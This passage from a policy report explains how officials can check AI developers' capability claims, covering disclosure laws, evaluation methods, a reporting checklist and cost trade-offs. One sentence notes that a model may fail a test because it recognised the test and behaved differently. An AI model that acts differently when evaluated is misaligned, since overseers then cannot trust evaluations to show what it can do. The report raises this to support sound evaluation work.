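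Stock market listings could narrow this gap. Without having to prove intent, investors can sue a company over a material falsehood in its share registration document. Anthropic's filing for a listing is therefore more likely than a launch post to contain carefully worded claims.

### Statements about danger

Most of these laws were not written for statements about catastrophic risk, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about such risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report to the state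 on risks from models they use only internally.

The law can apply when a developer understates a dangerous ability, but it doesn't cover claims about mathematics or office work, and it exempts reasonable mistakes made in good faith. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, so that penalty would be less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

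The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, including the results. For the most capable models, the documentation must also describe the evaluation methods, the limitations they found and any attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine developers under these rules from August 2026. The Commission can demand the documents, but developers don't have to publish them. The duties mainly concern models on the EU market, so they may not apply to a model that its developer has used only internally, for example to prove a theorem.

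### The bills in Congress

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
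- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These proposals are aimed at dangerous models rather than inflated announcements, but they would also help in judging claims, mainly by providing better evidence. For example, with evaluators inside the companies, the government could have checked Anthropic's account of Mythos before Bessent and Powell called in the banks.

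### What each check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's documents | What the developer reports testing, and under what settings | Whether it left out worse results | OpenAI's footnote about Astra's harness |
| Independent evaluation of the released model | What customers can get under stated settings | What an earlier or internal version did | Epoch AI's score for o3 |
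| Government testing before release | Dangerous abilities, while there is still time to prepare | How the model will perform against real, defended targets | Britain's tests of Mythos Preview |
| Evaluators inside the company | How internal models perform and how staff use them | Anything outsiders can confirm, if the company redacts the evidence | METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic |
| Computer-checked proof | That the formal statement is true | Who had the ideas, or what else the system can do | OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof |

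Checking a claim against the developer's own documents takes the least effort, but those documents seem to be getting less informative. *Frontier Lag*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' disclosures, fell from 58 to 40 over two editions.

It is easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. One well-documented success is enough to show that the ability exists. But a model that succeeds at a simulated attack 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10), so ten failures don't rule out a dangerous ability. A model may also fail because the testers used poor prompts or too little computing power, or because it recognised the test and behaved differently.

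The right check depends on the decision. A hospital buying software needs a test of the released product on its own patients' records, and gains little from knowing what an internal model achieved. A finance ministry worried about attacks on banks needs to know what internal models can do before they are released, because attackers can buy a model once it is on sale.

### Thirteen things to disclose

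A reporting checklist lists the facts that anyone publishing a result should include. Medicine has used such checklists for years, and several now cover AI, but most of those are for clinical trials or for models that predict patients' outcomes. *Frontier Lag* proposes a checklist called VERSIO-AI for ordinary tests of a named language model. Its 13 items cover which model the researchers tested, how it compares with others in its family, how they set it up, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

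Suppose a university announces, "Leading AI matches heart specialists. In our study, ChatGPT read 200 heart traces as accurately as hospital cardiologists." Eight of the items identify what this announcement leaves out.

| Item | In the announcement | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version | "ChatGPT" | The model's identifier, because ChatGPT has run on many models |
| 3. Date of the test | Nothing | At least the month |
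| 5. Capability frame (the best AI, or a particular product) | "Leading AI" | Whether the model really was among the best available |
| 6. Comparator | "Hospital cardiologists" | How many, how experienced, and whether they saw the same traces |
| 7. Reasoning mode | Nothing | Whether step-by-step reasoning was on or off |
| 9. Tools and retrieval | Nothing | Whether the model could look up the traces online |
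| 12. Settings and number of runs | Nothing | Whether 200 traces means one attempt each or the best of several |
| 13. Fit between conclusion and evidence | "Matches heart specialists" | Whether the study could have detected a meaningful difference |

Under the proposal, journals should reject a paper that is missing any of items 1, 5 and 7, the "Core 3". About two sentences would usually be enough to cover all three. The university could have written: "In March 2026 we tested gpt-5.4-mini, a small, low-cost model, with reasoning switched off. Our results describe that model, not the best AI available." That wording also gives the date, and it leaves no basis for the phrase "Leading AI".

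The checklist is still a draft. A companion document sets a different minimum (the model version and the test date), and Gringras and Salahshoor haven't yet reconciled the two. The date seems at least as useful as the capability frame, because a reader who knows the model and the month can usually work out how far the model was behind the best AI at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but acknowledge that a separate study would be needed to show whether the checklist had caused any improvement.

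VERSIO-AI also provides no way to detect a false answer or a hidden result, and a company could complete all 13 items and still write an inflated headline. No journal editor can reject a launch post. Government buyers could partly fill that role by refusing to consider a product until its seller supplies the Core 3 and the test date.

### What to do when a new claim arrives

An official can respond to a striking claim without either believing or ignoring it. The steps below start with those that take few resources and are easy to undo.

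| When | Steps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | Save the announcement and its footnotes; write the claim as one sentence that a test could settle; list the decisions that depend on it | It takes an hour or two, and posts disappear |
| Within a week | Send the developer written questions; ask who could test the claim and how long it would take; warn the organisations most exposed if it is true | A careful warning does little harm if the claim is false |
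| While outsiders check | Add monitoring, speed up software repairs or run a small pilot, each with an end date | These steps limit the damage and can stop |
| After outside confirmation | Buy the system widely, replace staff, or start or close a large programme | These steps are expensive and hard to reverse |

The written questions should cover the version tested, the settings, the amount of human help and the number of failed attempts. They also change the developer's legal position, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency about its official business is a crime, even if no one bought anything. An answer to an official is therefore better evidence than a post, though it can still be wrong.

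News reports and another ministry's briefing don't count as outside confirmation if they are based on the same announcement. Officials should also check claims that AI can't do something, starting with which model failed and when, before they cancel a programme or delay a precaution.

Waiting can also do harm. Suppose a company announces that its model can break into a country's hospital record systems. Replacing the systems urgently would cost $40 million, which would be wasted if the claim were false. An outside test would show whether the claim is true in four weeks. The official gives the claim a 43% chance of being true, the figure from the earlier example of a bare announcement.

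If the official acts at once, the expected waste is 57% of $40 million, or $22.8 million. If the official waits and the claim is true, attackers have four weeks to do damage.

| Damage per week if the claim is true | Expected cost of waiting four weeks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.43 × 4 × $5 million = $8.6 million | Wait |
| $20 million | 0.43 × 4 × $20 million = $34.4 million | Act now |
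| $20 million, halved by $1 million of temporary precautions | 0.43 × 4 × $10 million + $1 million = $18.2 million | Take the precautions and wait |

The calculation assumes that the test is conclusive and that replacing the systems would stop the attacks immediately. In practice, replacement takes months, which makes the temporary precautions more valuable. With those precautions in place, each week of waiting costs an expected $4.3 million, so it would not be worth waiting for a test that took longer than about five weeks.
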